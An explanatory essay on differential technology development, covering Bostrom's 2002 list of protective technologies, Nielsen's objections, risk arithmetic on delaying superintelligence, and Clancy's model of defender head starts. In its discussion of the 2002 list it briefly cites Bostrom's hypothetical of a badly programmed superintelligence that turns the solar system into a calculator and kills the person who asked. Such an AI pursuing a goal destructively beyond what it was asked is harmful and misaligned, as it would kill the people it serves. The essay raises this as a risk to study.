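# Differential technology development and its lists of protective AI applications

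## Why the order of inventions matters

Differential technology development (DTD) is a proposal for making new technology less dangerous by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments, funders and researchers would speed up the technologies that lower risk and hold back the ones that raise it, so that protection is in place before the danger it guards against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". A group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, recast it in 2022 as a principle of responsible innovation. Since 2025, research groups and think tanks have published lists of protective AI applications that they want built early.

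Climate policy already works roughly this way. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take the push for low-emission technologies as their model. A solar panel's only effect on a coal plant, for example, is to make it easier to close. Anders Sandberg, one of the same group, describes a much older precedent in his book chapter *Differential Technology Development*. The Mohists, the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. As this suggests, "technology" need not mean hardware. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, see merit in a definition that includes methods, techniques and principles for designing institutions.

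Much of the case for working on the order of technologies, and not only on which ones to allow, comes from pessimism about bans. Sandberg starts from what Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is even roughly right, a dangerous technology that one government blocks today will be developed later somewhere else, and the open question is what protections the world will have by then. Nobody can prove the conjecture, but the case for differential technology development requires only the much weaker claim that some dangerous technologies are hard to stop permanently and that people can change when the dangers or the protections arrive.

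### Vaccines before voyages

Sandberg illustrates the idea by imagining that vaccines had existed before Europeans began making long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why vaccines (or antibiotics) had to come later, and he thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492, but the environmental historian John McNeill, quoted in Nautilus, dates the first big smallpox outbreak in the Americas to 1518 and the first big measles outbreak to 1531–32. Slow ships were probably part of the reason for the delay. Gavi's *How pioneering ocean voyages transmitted diseases far and wide* describes simulations by the researchers Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith in which a fast-spreading disease could infect everyone on board who could catch it and die out before the ship reached port. Edward Jenner first tested his cowpox vaccine in 1796,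 nearly 280 years after the first big smallpox outbreak in the Americas.

If the order had been reversed, vaccination with cowpox might have been routine in Spanish ports in 1490. To survive an ocean crossing, smallpox generally has to spread from person to person on board for weeks, which requires enough people who can still catch it. Vaccinating the crew and passengers would have broken this chain of infection, even if nobody in the Americas knew that vaccines existed. If an infected sailor had landed anyway, people on shore would have had a way to contain the outbreak.

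Sailing ships and vaccines could have been invented in either order, because neither depends on the other. The first vaccine also required little science. Works in Progress' *The golden age of vaccine development* calls the early vaccines serendipitous, since scientists took another 90 years to formulate germ theory and couldn't see the smallpox virus until the electron microscope arrived half a century after that. Jenner built on the observation that people who had caught cowpox seemed to escape smallpox, which someone could have acted on centuries earlier.

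The example is weaker than Sandberg makes it sound. His claim holds up fairly well for smallpox but badly for New World epidemics as a whole. His historical support is a footnote on smallpox inoculation, which Chinese sources document from 1549, three decades after the outbreak of 1518, though it may go back several centuries further, to the Song dynasty. Inoculation is also cruder than vaccination, because it means deliberately infecting a healthy person with material from a smallpox patient, and the inoculated person can pass the disease on. Cowpox, which protects against smallpox, does not protect against measles, and a measles vaccine required twentieth-century laboratory methods.

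Sandberg's second, more tentative counterfactual has space rocketry developed before the discovery of radioactivity and the invention of nuclear weapons. He sees at least some possibility that humanity would then have had settlements off the planet by the time it could fight a nuclear war, which would have made it much harder to wipe out. This scenario would require far more of history to have gone differently than the cowpox vaccine example does.

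### How technologies affect one another

The vaccine example works because ships and vaccines are independent of each other, but many technologies depend on earlier ones. A telescope requires clear glass and a telegraph requires electricity, and no amount of funding would have produced either without its precondition. People can sometimes see such a dependency far in advance. In 1714, Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Dependencies can also be loose. A computer needs switching components, but these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors.

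A technology can also change what another one does. Radio made the telephone mobile, and computers brought programmable control to anything that runs on electricity. Some technologies replace others, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. DTD depends on these two kinds of interaction, since a protective technology has to make the dangerous technology itself safer, limit its effects from outside, or offer a less risky way to get the same benefit.

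When inventions don't depend on one another, the order in which they appear is often accidental. Sandberg points to "sleeping beauties", such as long-distance semaphore systems, which people knew how to make long before anybody put in the money or effort. An accidental order could have been different, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence the order of future inventions.

However, accidents of timing can have lasting effects. The technology that arrives first often has a head start in investment and development, and it can set the standard that later products have to meet. Its users also attract more users, since a telephone network with a million subscribers is worth more to the next customer than one with ten. Sandberg adds that early technologies shape public attitudes and the regulations that later ones face. These effects help a protective technology if it arrives early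 and hurt it if it arrives late.

He gives an example of a safeguard that came late. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. The locks were mandatory, but the weapons and the routines for handling them already existed, and the military resented the change. Installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Security engineers similarly advise building security in from the start rather than adding it later.

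### Existential risk, dual use and the balance of attack and defence

Bostrom proposed DTD with existential risks in mind. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines these as threats that could wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His example is all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which might have ended civilisation for good. A smaller nuclear exchange, say between India and Pakistan, would be horrifying but would not count, because humanity as a whole could recover. DTD also applies to much less severe dangers, as the climate and smallpox cases show.

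A dual-use technology can be used both for protection (or some other good end) and for harm. Nuclear technology is the standard example. Bostrom notes that, from an engineering point of view, people could use it only for peaceful purposes such as reactors. In practice, it may be very hard to keep anyone from also building weapons with it. Dual use is a problem for DTD because speeding up such a technology speeds up both uses.

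The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. Bostrom cites a mousepox experiment as evidence that it can shift toward attackers. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally created a strain that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. The vaccine existed before the new strain, as DTD recommends, but an early defence helps only to the extent that it works against later threats.

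### Invention, deployment and access

"Arriving first" can refer to invention, when somebody first makes a technology work; deployment, when it is used in the world at some scale; or access, meaning who can get hold of it. People can try to change the order of any of these, but each requires different tools. *Differential technological development*, an introduction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the timing of a technology, the people who develop it and the circumstances all matter, as well as whether anybody develops it at all.

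Smallpox shows that a protection can exist long before it reaches the people who need it. If healers in China were inoculating people under the Song dynasty, then a form of protection existed long before Columbus sailed, but it was of no use to a Spanish crew that had never heard of it. California is a clearer case because, according to Nautilus, smallpox did not arrive there until the early 1800s, a few years after Jenner's first vaccination. Although the vaccine came first there, it protected only the people who received it.

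*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical historical gap between a scientific discovery and the resulting technology at about twenty years. A funder who is warned early can use that time to work on protection. Access usually widens later still, because capabilities tend to get cheaper. At its peak, the atomic bomb project took about 0.1% of American workers and 0.2% of US GDP, which very few countries could have afforded. A weapon that a small group could afford would be a different problem, even if it were no more destructive. For this reason Bostrom, writing about nanotechnology in 2002, wanted defences deployed before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers.

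Deployment may be the easiest of the three to adjust, since it can still be changed after the invention exists. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a work of economic theory, mainly argues for going slowly in order to learn whether a technology is harmful, but it adds that slow scaling also buys time for mitigation such as vaccines or AI safety research. In the extended model, a harmful technology becomes safe at a rate $\lambda(l,t)$, where $l$ is the scale of use and $t$ is time. That rate stays the same or falls as $l$ grows, so harms are no easier to fix at large scale and may well be harder. Delay therefore lets people learn more before they commit and gives mitigation a better chance of working while use is still small.

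*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the timing problem as an inequality. Let $\tau_{\rm AI}$ be the typical interval between one consequential change in AI capability reaching deployment and the next, and let $\tau_{\rm response}$ be the time that people need to assess such a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. There is a possible mismatch when

$$\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}.$$

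Suppose a company deploys a significantly more capable system every four months but needs nine months to test each one and build safeguards for it. By the time the safeguards for the first system are ready, two more have come out. This delay does not by itself show that the gap between capability and control will widen, which happens only if capability grows faster than control. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, the changes may be small, or the company may hold a system back until the controls are ready.

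### Where AI comes in

AI can be the danger that people want to prepare for, but it can also help protect against other dangers or against AI itself. How it can help depends partly on the kind of system. Developers build and train a narrow system for one task or field. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is very good at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

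General capability is how well a system performs across many kinds of task, including ones it was not built for. For example, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 language model that newer models have since overtaken, was not built as a virology tool. Yet BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international expert assessment, reports that o3 outperforms 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That skill is dual-use because it is as useful to someone making a pathogen as to someone making a vaccine.

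A protective AI application is a use of AI, by a narrow system or a general model, that is meant to lower a large-scale risk. Which applications have people named, and do they need general models more powerful than those already in use? If they do, nobody can have the protection before the powerful general systems that may themselves be the danger, and the order that DTD's advocates want is impossible. If a narrow system or a general model no stronger than today's is enough, people could start building these applications now.

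## Bostrom's 2002 proposal and its first list

Bostrom's original proposal is five paragraphs long and forms section 9.4 of *Existential Risks*, a paper that mostly catalogues ways humanity could come to ruin. Bostrom defines differential technological development as an attempt to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up the implementation of beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous.

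Read literally, this policy is very broad. A better washing machine is a beneficial technology, so speeding up its implementation would count. Without the priority for risk-reducing technologies, the definition would amount to advice to invent good things and not bad ones. Bostrom also writes of implementation rather than invention, so keeping a dangerous design out of production counts as DTD even though the design already exists.

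### The argument from leaky bans

Bostrom first argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. He limits the claim to a world like ours, with many independent states and relatively little surveillance, and to technologies that don't require rare materials or large factories. Nuclear weapons require both, which makes a secret nuclear weapons programme easier to find than a secret nanotechnology laboratory.

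How strictly a ban must be enforced depends on how much harm a single violation can do. Bostrom thinks imperfect enforcement may be enough for a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, presumably because a little illegal production does only a little damage. He contrasts this with destructive nanobots, bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves in the natural environment. A single release could end the human species, so a ban might achieve nothing even if 99% of laboratories obeyed it.

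People can still affect how fast various technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. Bostrom adds in brackets that the extent of this power "depends on how we define 'we'". This qualification is bigger than it looks, because the US government can shift the order of inventions in ways that a graduate student can't. He concludes that policy should aim at timing because policy can change it.

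Slowing down a lucrative technology can still be feasible when nobody can reliably ban it, because the delay has to last only until the protection is ready. If a defence takes fifteen years to build and a ban on the corresponding weapon begins to fail after twenty, the ban has lasted long enough for DTD's purposes, even though it has failed as a permanent measure.

Bostrom relies on this kind of delay in the previous section. He imagines that a leading laboratory, with others close behind, has built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision, at a time when dangerous replicators look much easier to build than any defence against them. He wants temporary limits on the use of assemblers, though not necessarily a ban, and thorough monitoring until reliable countermeasures are in place. States that refused to sign up would face pressure from the others and,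 if all persuasion failed, force, so the half of DTD that holds technologies back can be very coercive.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom is still too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but leave him better off. He also argues that a technology's commercial potential can change, because public opposition can raise the cost of developing it until firms give up. He thinks this plausibly happened with some kinds of nuclear technology.

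A technology also doesn't always spread quickly once somebody has it. Nielsen's example is ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressured ASML to restrict its sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

Nielsen is right that leaky bans can help, but his point refines differential technology development more than it challenges it. A decade of delay helps a lot if somebody uses it to build a defence, but much less against a self-replicating weapon with no defence in sight, where one failure is as bad as a hundred. Bostrom's argument is strongest for that kind of technology, and his opening claim about everything with large commercial potential is broader than he needs.

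### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture is a later, more general form of this pessimism about bans. It holds that every important basic capability eventually arrives unless research stops. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) argues that even if funders neglected a capability for a century, research elsewhere would continue and scientific instruments would improve. Eventually somebody would reach the capability by an indirect route, or the direct route would become so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. On this argument, funding decisions can change only when the capability arrives.

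The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever reaches it, or it might depend on one particular technology that nobody ever happens to develop, even though research continues. Bostrom allows that someone might find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true, and might then look for exceptions.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than the particular technologies that provide them. Somebody who accepts it can therefore still believe in permanent bans on particular technologies, at least where a safer one does the same job. For example, people could permanently give up refrigerators that run on an ozone-destroying gas and still keep food cold. The conjecture also leaves open what people do with a capability once they have it. Bostrom notes that the consequences may depend on the order in which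 technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures of the societies that receive them.

### What Bostrom put on the list

Bostrom names his protective technologies in the same five paragraphs but gives no method for choosing them. He explains how some of them would help, and the purpose of the others is obvious enough.

| Technology to bring forward | Danger it addresses | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
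| Nanotechnology defence systems | Self-replicating nanoscale weapons | Stop replicators that somebody releases |
| Vaccines, antibacterial drugs, antiviral drugs | Engineered and natural disease | Prevent or treat infection |
| Protective gear | Engineered and natural disease | Keep the pathogen out of the body |
| Sensors and diagnostics | Engineered and natural disease | Reveal the pathogen and who carries it |
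| Superintelligence | A broad range of threats | Advise on policy and speed up other defences |
| Intelligence augmentation | A broad range of threats | Make people smarter |
| Information technology | A broad range of threats | Make people smarter, individually and together |
| Surveillance | A broad range of threats | Make necessary regulation easier to enforce |

Bostrom wants to delay biological warfare agents and the means of delivering them, and to keep offensive nanotechnology from spreading before defences are in place. He also recommends peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper, though he does not count these as technologies.

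The choices follow from what Bostrom feared most at the time. Earlier in the paper he ranks the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. He expected a destructive nanobot to be considerably easier to make than an effective defence, so the weapon would probably exist for a time before the defence did.

Even if defences against a limited attack arrived before any terrorist had a replicator, they would not necessarily stop a rival state. States with nanotechnology could still get into an arms race, and Bostrom cites an argument that each would have stronger reasons to strike first than the nuclear powers ever had.

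The biological items on the list have held up best. Vaccines, drugs, protective gear and diagnostics all exist, and they are useful even if nobody ever builds a biological weapon. Bostrom similarly argues in a neighbouring section that measures that contain ordinary epidemics would also reduce the risk of an extinction-level one. He thought more spending on civil defence, disease monitoring and stockpiles of antidotes would probably be cost-effective even for someone who ignored existential risk.

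Bostrom calls a technology neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a country "we identify as responsible" develops it, in which case it is an advantage over potential enemies. This exception makes the list depend on who draws it up. An American strategist and a Chinese one could both accept the rule and reach opposite conclusions about the same missile guidance system. Nielsen objects that even neutral technologies shift power within a society towards technocrats. He thinks DTD rests on the assumption that "the cure for technology is more technology".

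Surveillance is the strangest item on the list. In footnote 21, Bostrom concedes that dictators could use it and that smarter villains would be more effective, but he still thinks these technologies are well worth promoting on balance. For surveillance he adds a condition, borrowed from the writer David Brin, that everyone should be able to watch the agencies that watch them.

This condition matters because elsewhere in the paper Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to prevent revolt. This could hold humanity back permanently, which is an existential catastrophe by his own definition. Whether surveillance lowers risk therefore depends mostly on who can use it and on whom. Nielsen expects it to raise risk by default.

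The list also omits methods for giving a superintelligence the right goals, although it includes superintelligence itself. By the logic of section 9.4, these methods should be near the top, because Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the causes of sudden extinction. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

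### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom lists superintelligence as protective because he thinks humanity will have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that having it early would help with everything else. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and an adequate defence.

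The reverse order has no such advantage, because nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception Bostrom allows is uploading, or copying a human mind from a brain into a computer, which nanotechnology would make much easier. Someone who thinks uploads are the right path to superintelligence might therefore want nanotechnology first.

The claim about the dangerous period is easier to assess with numbers. Let $O$ be the years of ordinary human research needed to build a dangerous replicator, and $D$ the years needed to build a defence. If superintelligence makes work on the replicator $s_O$ times as fast and work on the defence $s_D$ times as fast, the world is exposed for

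$$\frac{D}{s_D}-\frac{O}{s_O}$$

years. Say the replicator takes 10 years and the defence takes 30. Without superintelligence the exposure lasts 20 years. If superintelligence makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, the replicator arrives after one year and the defence after three, so the exposure lasts only two.

Nielsen finds it "not obvious at all" that things would go this way. He replies that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped offence more than defence. For example, if it made replicator research ten times as fast and defensive research only 1.25 times as fast, the exposure would grow from 20 years to 23.

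However, Nielsen's reply is a bit hasty. If superintelligence made offence ten times as fast and defence five times as fast, it would favour offence, yet the exposure would shrink from 20 years to 5. His objection still stands because the length of the exposure isn't all that matters. The replicator would arrive after one year instead of ten, so governments would have less time to prepare, and attackers with a superintelligence might do far more damage per year. The argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured, and Bostrom's conclusion needs more support than he gives it.

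Bostrom's argument also depends on the superintelligence doing what its makers want, and on its makers having decent goals. A badly programmed superintelligence would offer little protection against nanobots. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom warns that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, the whole future might reflect that group's values. Superintelligence therefore belongs on the list only if someone first solves the safety problem that the list leaves out.

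Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 this had reversed. He wonders how much such lists reflect the dangers people are talking about at the time. Still, he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that developing superintelligence and using it for protection will be essential, which he calls unsettling.

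### State risk and step risk

Even if humanity must eventually face the dangers of superintelligence, those dangers may be larger or smaller depending on when it does. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom clarifies this by distinguishing two kinds of risk.

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Asteroids are a simple example, since every year without a way to deflect them adds another year's chance of being hit. A step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as building the first superintelligence. Delaying that transition may make it safer if people use the time to prepare, but state risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

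Bostrom still expected a successful superintelligence to remove many of these state risks. A blog summary of the book's fourteenth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes him as predicting that risks from nature, such as supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, would be "virtually eliminated". On his view, delaying superintelligence would therefore prolong exposure to these risks.

An invented example shows how to work it out. Suppose that the state risks which superintelligence would end come to 0.1% a year. The chance that at least one of these disasters happens during a ten-year delay is

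$$1-(1-0.001)^{10}\approx 0.00996,$$

or about one percentage point. The delay is worth it only if it reduces the risk of the AI transition by more than roughly that much. More exactly, let $p_0$ be the transition risk without the delay and $p_1$ the risk with it. Delay improves the odds of survival when

$$(1-0.001)^{10}(1-p_1)>1-p_0.$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, then $p_1$ has to be below about 9.1%, which seems a modest goal for ten years' work on AI safety. But if the state risk were 1% a year, the same delay would add almost 10 percentage points of risk. The work would then have to cut the transition risk from 10% to less than half a percent, which hardly any safety programme could be sure of achieving.

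A lot depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 27*, online discussion notes on the book, Bostrom judges the state risks low compared with the step risk from AI. This is a major reason he regards fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. Kenzi Amodei disagrees in the notes and brings up the Great Filter.

The Great Filter is an answer to the question of why nobody has seen any aliens. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, then civilisations like ours usually fail. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers might still spread visibly through space, so one could argue that the absence of visible aliens is more a reason to fear the other disasters, which would make waiting more dangerous.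 This would be a weak basis for policy, because the improbable step may well be in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that we can learn little about humanity's chances from Great Filter arguments.

Whether delay is worthwhile also depends on whose lives count. According to the discussion notes, someone who cares mainly about people alive today should favour speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die. In a 2002 footnote, Bostrom puts the global death rate at 150,000 people a day. Over ten years, that is about 550 million deaths, or around 7% of a world population of eight billion. If an early superintelligence could have saved nearly all of these people, which is very uncertain, a ten-year delay would have to cut the transition risk by roughly eight percentage points, rather than one, to be worthwhile. From what the book calls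 the impersonal perspective, which gives no special weight to people who already exist, those deaths matter much less than the loss of the whole future.

The same method applies to the order of superintelligence and nanotechnology. Suppose the AI transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if people face it alone but 1% if they have a superintelligence to help. The chance of surviving both is then 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, if superintelligence comes first, as Bostrom prefers, and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, if nanotechnology does.

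If the extra years before superintelligence allowed enough safety research to halve its risk to 10%, developing nanotechnology first would give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the preferred order would reverse. Bostrom's phrase "no matter what" supports the claim that the AI risk is unavoidable, but his argument also requires that risk to stay about the same size however long people prepare. Someone who doubts this could still want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but would want both to arrive later.

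### From technologies to ideas

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a broader version, called "differential intellectual progress", and treated Bostrom's proposal as a special case of it. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* quotes their definition, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The broader version also covers work that isn't technology in the usual sense, such as a philosophical argument about what goals a machine should have, which might reduce risk as much as a technology would.

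For AI, Muehlhauser and Salamon want progress on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety to outpace progress on capability, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before arbitrary superhuman AI. This fills the gap in the 2002 list, which counted superintelligence in general as protective. Muehlhauser and Salamon count only safe superintelligence, and they want to speed up the work that would make it safe.

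Applying the idea to all intellectual progress also raises the question of what to publish. Bostrom had already noted that the researchers who accidentally made the lethal mousepox virus soon reported their work in the open literature. Cotton-Barratt discusses the two subjects together in a set of lecture notes, *Differential progress and information hazards*. He expects the direction of progress to affect humanity's long-term future more than its speed does, and he asks when it is better not to share information.

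*Differential progress*, on the EA Forum, explains that Bostrom originally offered his proposal as an alternative to slowing down all technology. Technology can both raise and lower existential risk, so slowing all of it would delay the protections along with the dangers.

### The principle of 2014 and the vulnerable world

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the proposal a named principle, which he repeated in the same wording in 2019. The principle calls for holding back "dangerous and harmful technologies", especially ones that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce "the existential risks posed by nature or by other technologies".

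The principle differs from the 2002 definition in two ways. It concerns developing technologies rather than implementing them, so it applies at an earlier stage. It also gives priority to protection against natural dangers as well as technological ones, so asteroid deflection and any other technology that would help against natural dangers now clearly qualify. This broader scope adds to the case for superintelligence.

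Bostrom restated the proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely if technological development continues and the world stays in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global governance, and people have a wide range of motives.

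These are close to the background conditions of the 2002 argument, in which many independent powers and limited surveillance kept bans from being fully effective. In 2002 Bostrom mostly took these conditions as given and looked for a policy that would work despite them, but by 2019 he was asking whether to change them. He considers four responses: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

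DTD falls under the restriction of technology, which Bostrom thinks has only limited promise as a way of protecting a vulnerable world. He calls a general halt to invention "exceedingly unpromising", and he thinks a complete halt would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. DTD is more selective, but he no longer thinks it could protect a vulnerable world alone.

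His examples help explain why. In one, five semi-skilled people working for a year could release a biological agent that kills billions. DTD suits this case well because effective vaccines and protective gear might be ready before the agent is. In another, global warming is several times worse than it really is, and a great many people each contribute a little to the disaster. The obvious DTD response here is to make clean energy cheap early.

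Nuclear strategy is a harder case because a technology that sounds protective could make war more likely. Many strategists think the superpowers' standoff became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both sides could reliably retaliate after being attacked, largely because they had submarines the enemy couldn't find. Bostrom imagines a technology that made missile submarines easy to track, which could have tempted either side to strike first. Keeping the peace would have required someone to hold back that detection system.

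DTD helps least when nobody knows that a technology is dangerous. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Twelve years earlier, physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had correctly calculated that it would not.

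## How to tell whether a technology reduces risk

The scientists who underestimated Castle Bravo's yield made an error about physics. Whether a technology will lower risk is usually harder to predict, because that also depends on how people use it. Bostrom's 2002 list came without a method for choosing its items, and anyone who draws up a new list needs some kind of test.

Nielsen notes that people often shorten DTD to the simple rule of working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones. He thinks the rule is much less clear than it looks and gives five examples. When he discusses them, people often deny that a case is ambiguous but disagree about the answer. Some tell him that a brain-computer interface is obviously defensive, and others that it is obviously offensive.

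### The hard cases

A second-strike force, such as the missile submarines that let both Cold War powers retaliate after an attack, is meant to deter another country from using nuclear weapons, even though it can devastate that country. Nielsen thinks whether such a force counts as offensive or defensive may depend on the owner's institutions, its relations with other countries, its doctrine on the use of force, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. Identical submarines could therefore count as defensive in one country's hands and offensive in another's.

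Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was meant to shield the United States from long-range missiles, but many analysts argued that it would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the shield stops 90% of those fired. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 100 missiles get through, which is still a catastrophe. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the Soviet Union has only 100 left to fire back, and ten get through. The shield is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first. Soviet leaders could work this out and might act rashly in a crisis, even if no American president planned an attack.

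Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain to a machine. They might amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with a future superintelligence, but they might also give companies, governments or hackers a way to influence or even dominate their users. Nielsen thinks a lot depends on who owns the technology, how centralised and secure it is, and whether open-source versions exist. Developers haven't settled most of these questions, so anyone who classifies the technology today is partly guessing at their choices. A funder could back a secure, decentralised design instead of brain-computer interfaces in general.

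Vaccines look much safer, and Nielsen tends to think they are clearly protective on balance, but a government could deny a vaccine to its enemies or immunise its own side before releasing a pathogen. He compares this to reports of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox and relied on their own immunity. A vaccine developed in a biological weapons programme could make an attack more likely, even though the same vaccine in a public stockpile would make an attack less damaging.

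The fifth case is geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. Some people see it as a way to limit the damage from global warming, but Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has identified many risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. Nielsen says Bostrom's 2019 paper treats geoengineering as obviously offensive. This is a bit unfair, because the sentence he quotes only advises against forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own. Someone could agree with that and still support research on a method that only a large coalition of states could operate. The monsoon might still fail if a coalition used the method, so restricting who holds the technology would remove only some of the risk.

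Surveillance, which Bostrom listed as protective and Nielsen expects to raise risk by default, is hard to classify partly because the word covers very different technologies. Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, gives wiretaps, satellites and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens as examples of surveillance that can help the authorities stop harmful technology. Wastewater monitoring can reveal that a disease is circulating in a city without revealing who has it. Wiretaps are useful because they target particular people, which also makes them attractive to dictators, so it makes little sense to classify them with wastewater monitoring.

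### What survives the objection

These cases lead Nielsen to ask whether DTD is well enough defined to be a useful category. Funders increasingly use the idea to decide what to support, and they could make the world more dangerous by misclassifying a project. Nielsen has no satisfying replacement for the category, but he advises re-evaluating classifications regularly and getting independent evaluations from diverse sources. He also suggests more historical research on which technologies had surprising effects, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

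Refrigerators show why one evaluation isn't enough. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is toxic, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and Nielsen counts the switch as a case of the market working well to reduce risk. An assessor at the time could reasonably have listed CFCs as a protective technology. Scientists discovered only decades later that CFCs destroy the ozone layer.

Nielsen raises some hard cases, but he accepts that not every case is hard. He calls flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering clear examples of DTD, and he thinks people can often tell whether a current technology raises or lowers risk. A list limited to clear cases would still be useful.

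But DTD is mainly meant for new technologies and their long-run effects, which Nielsen finds hardest to classify. Aircraft safety also needs less outside help than most things. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, had three crashes in its first year and never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this kind of feedback a "safety loop" and thinks it works well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, but badly when the harm is slow, diffuse, hard to measure or borne by somebody else. The easiest technologies to classify are therefore often those the market would have made safer anyway.

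Vaccines against a future pandemic are probably an exception, since they are protective on balance and companies have little reason to develop one for a disease that nobody has yet. Technologies are also easier to judge when they are described specifically. A vaccine stockpile open to every country is a much clearer case than "vaccines", as is wastewater monitoring compared with "surveillance". A good list would describe its items in about this much detail and say who would control each one and what could change the judgment that it reduces risk.

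### Developments that help both sides

Bostrom's category of neutral developments, which help attackers and defenders equally, does not account for who gets the technology first. Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that faster science can favour defenders even if it produces offensive and defensive capabilities in fixed proportions.

Because capabilities tend to get cheaper with time, large organisations can use new ones years before small groups can. Most people don't want to hurt others, so Clancy expects groups that do to be relatively small. They also have to recruit in secret, while a vaccine developer can advertise for staff, raise money openly and ask experts worldwide for criticism. In 2020, about one in every 20 to 25 scientific papers related to Covid-19, up from almost none the year before, and no terrorist group could mobilise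 research on anything like that scale.

The model needs only a few quantities. Let $A_0$ be the number of technological capabilities at the start and $g$ the rate at which science adds to them each year. Large organisations get each new capability immediately and small ones get it $T$ years later, so that after $t$ years (with $t>T$) they have respectively

$$A_t=(1+g)^tA_0 \quad\text{and}\quad a_t=(1+g)^{t-T}A_0.$$

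A share $s$ of capabilities is safe, which here means useful for defence, and a share $o$ is offensive. Clancy assumes that only small organisations use the offensive ones. The ratio of defensive capabilities in the hands of large organisations to offensive capabilities in the hands of small ones is then

$$\frac{sA_t}{oa_t}=\frac{s(1+g)^T}{o}.$$

This ratio rises with $g$ because defenders always have a head start of $T$ years, and faster science gives them more new capabilities in that time.

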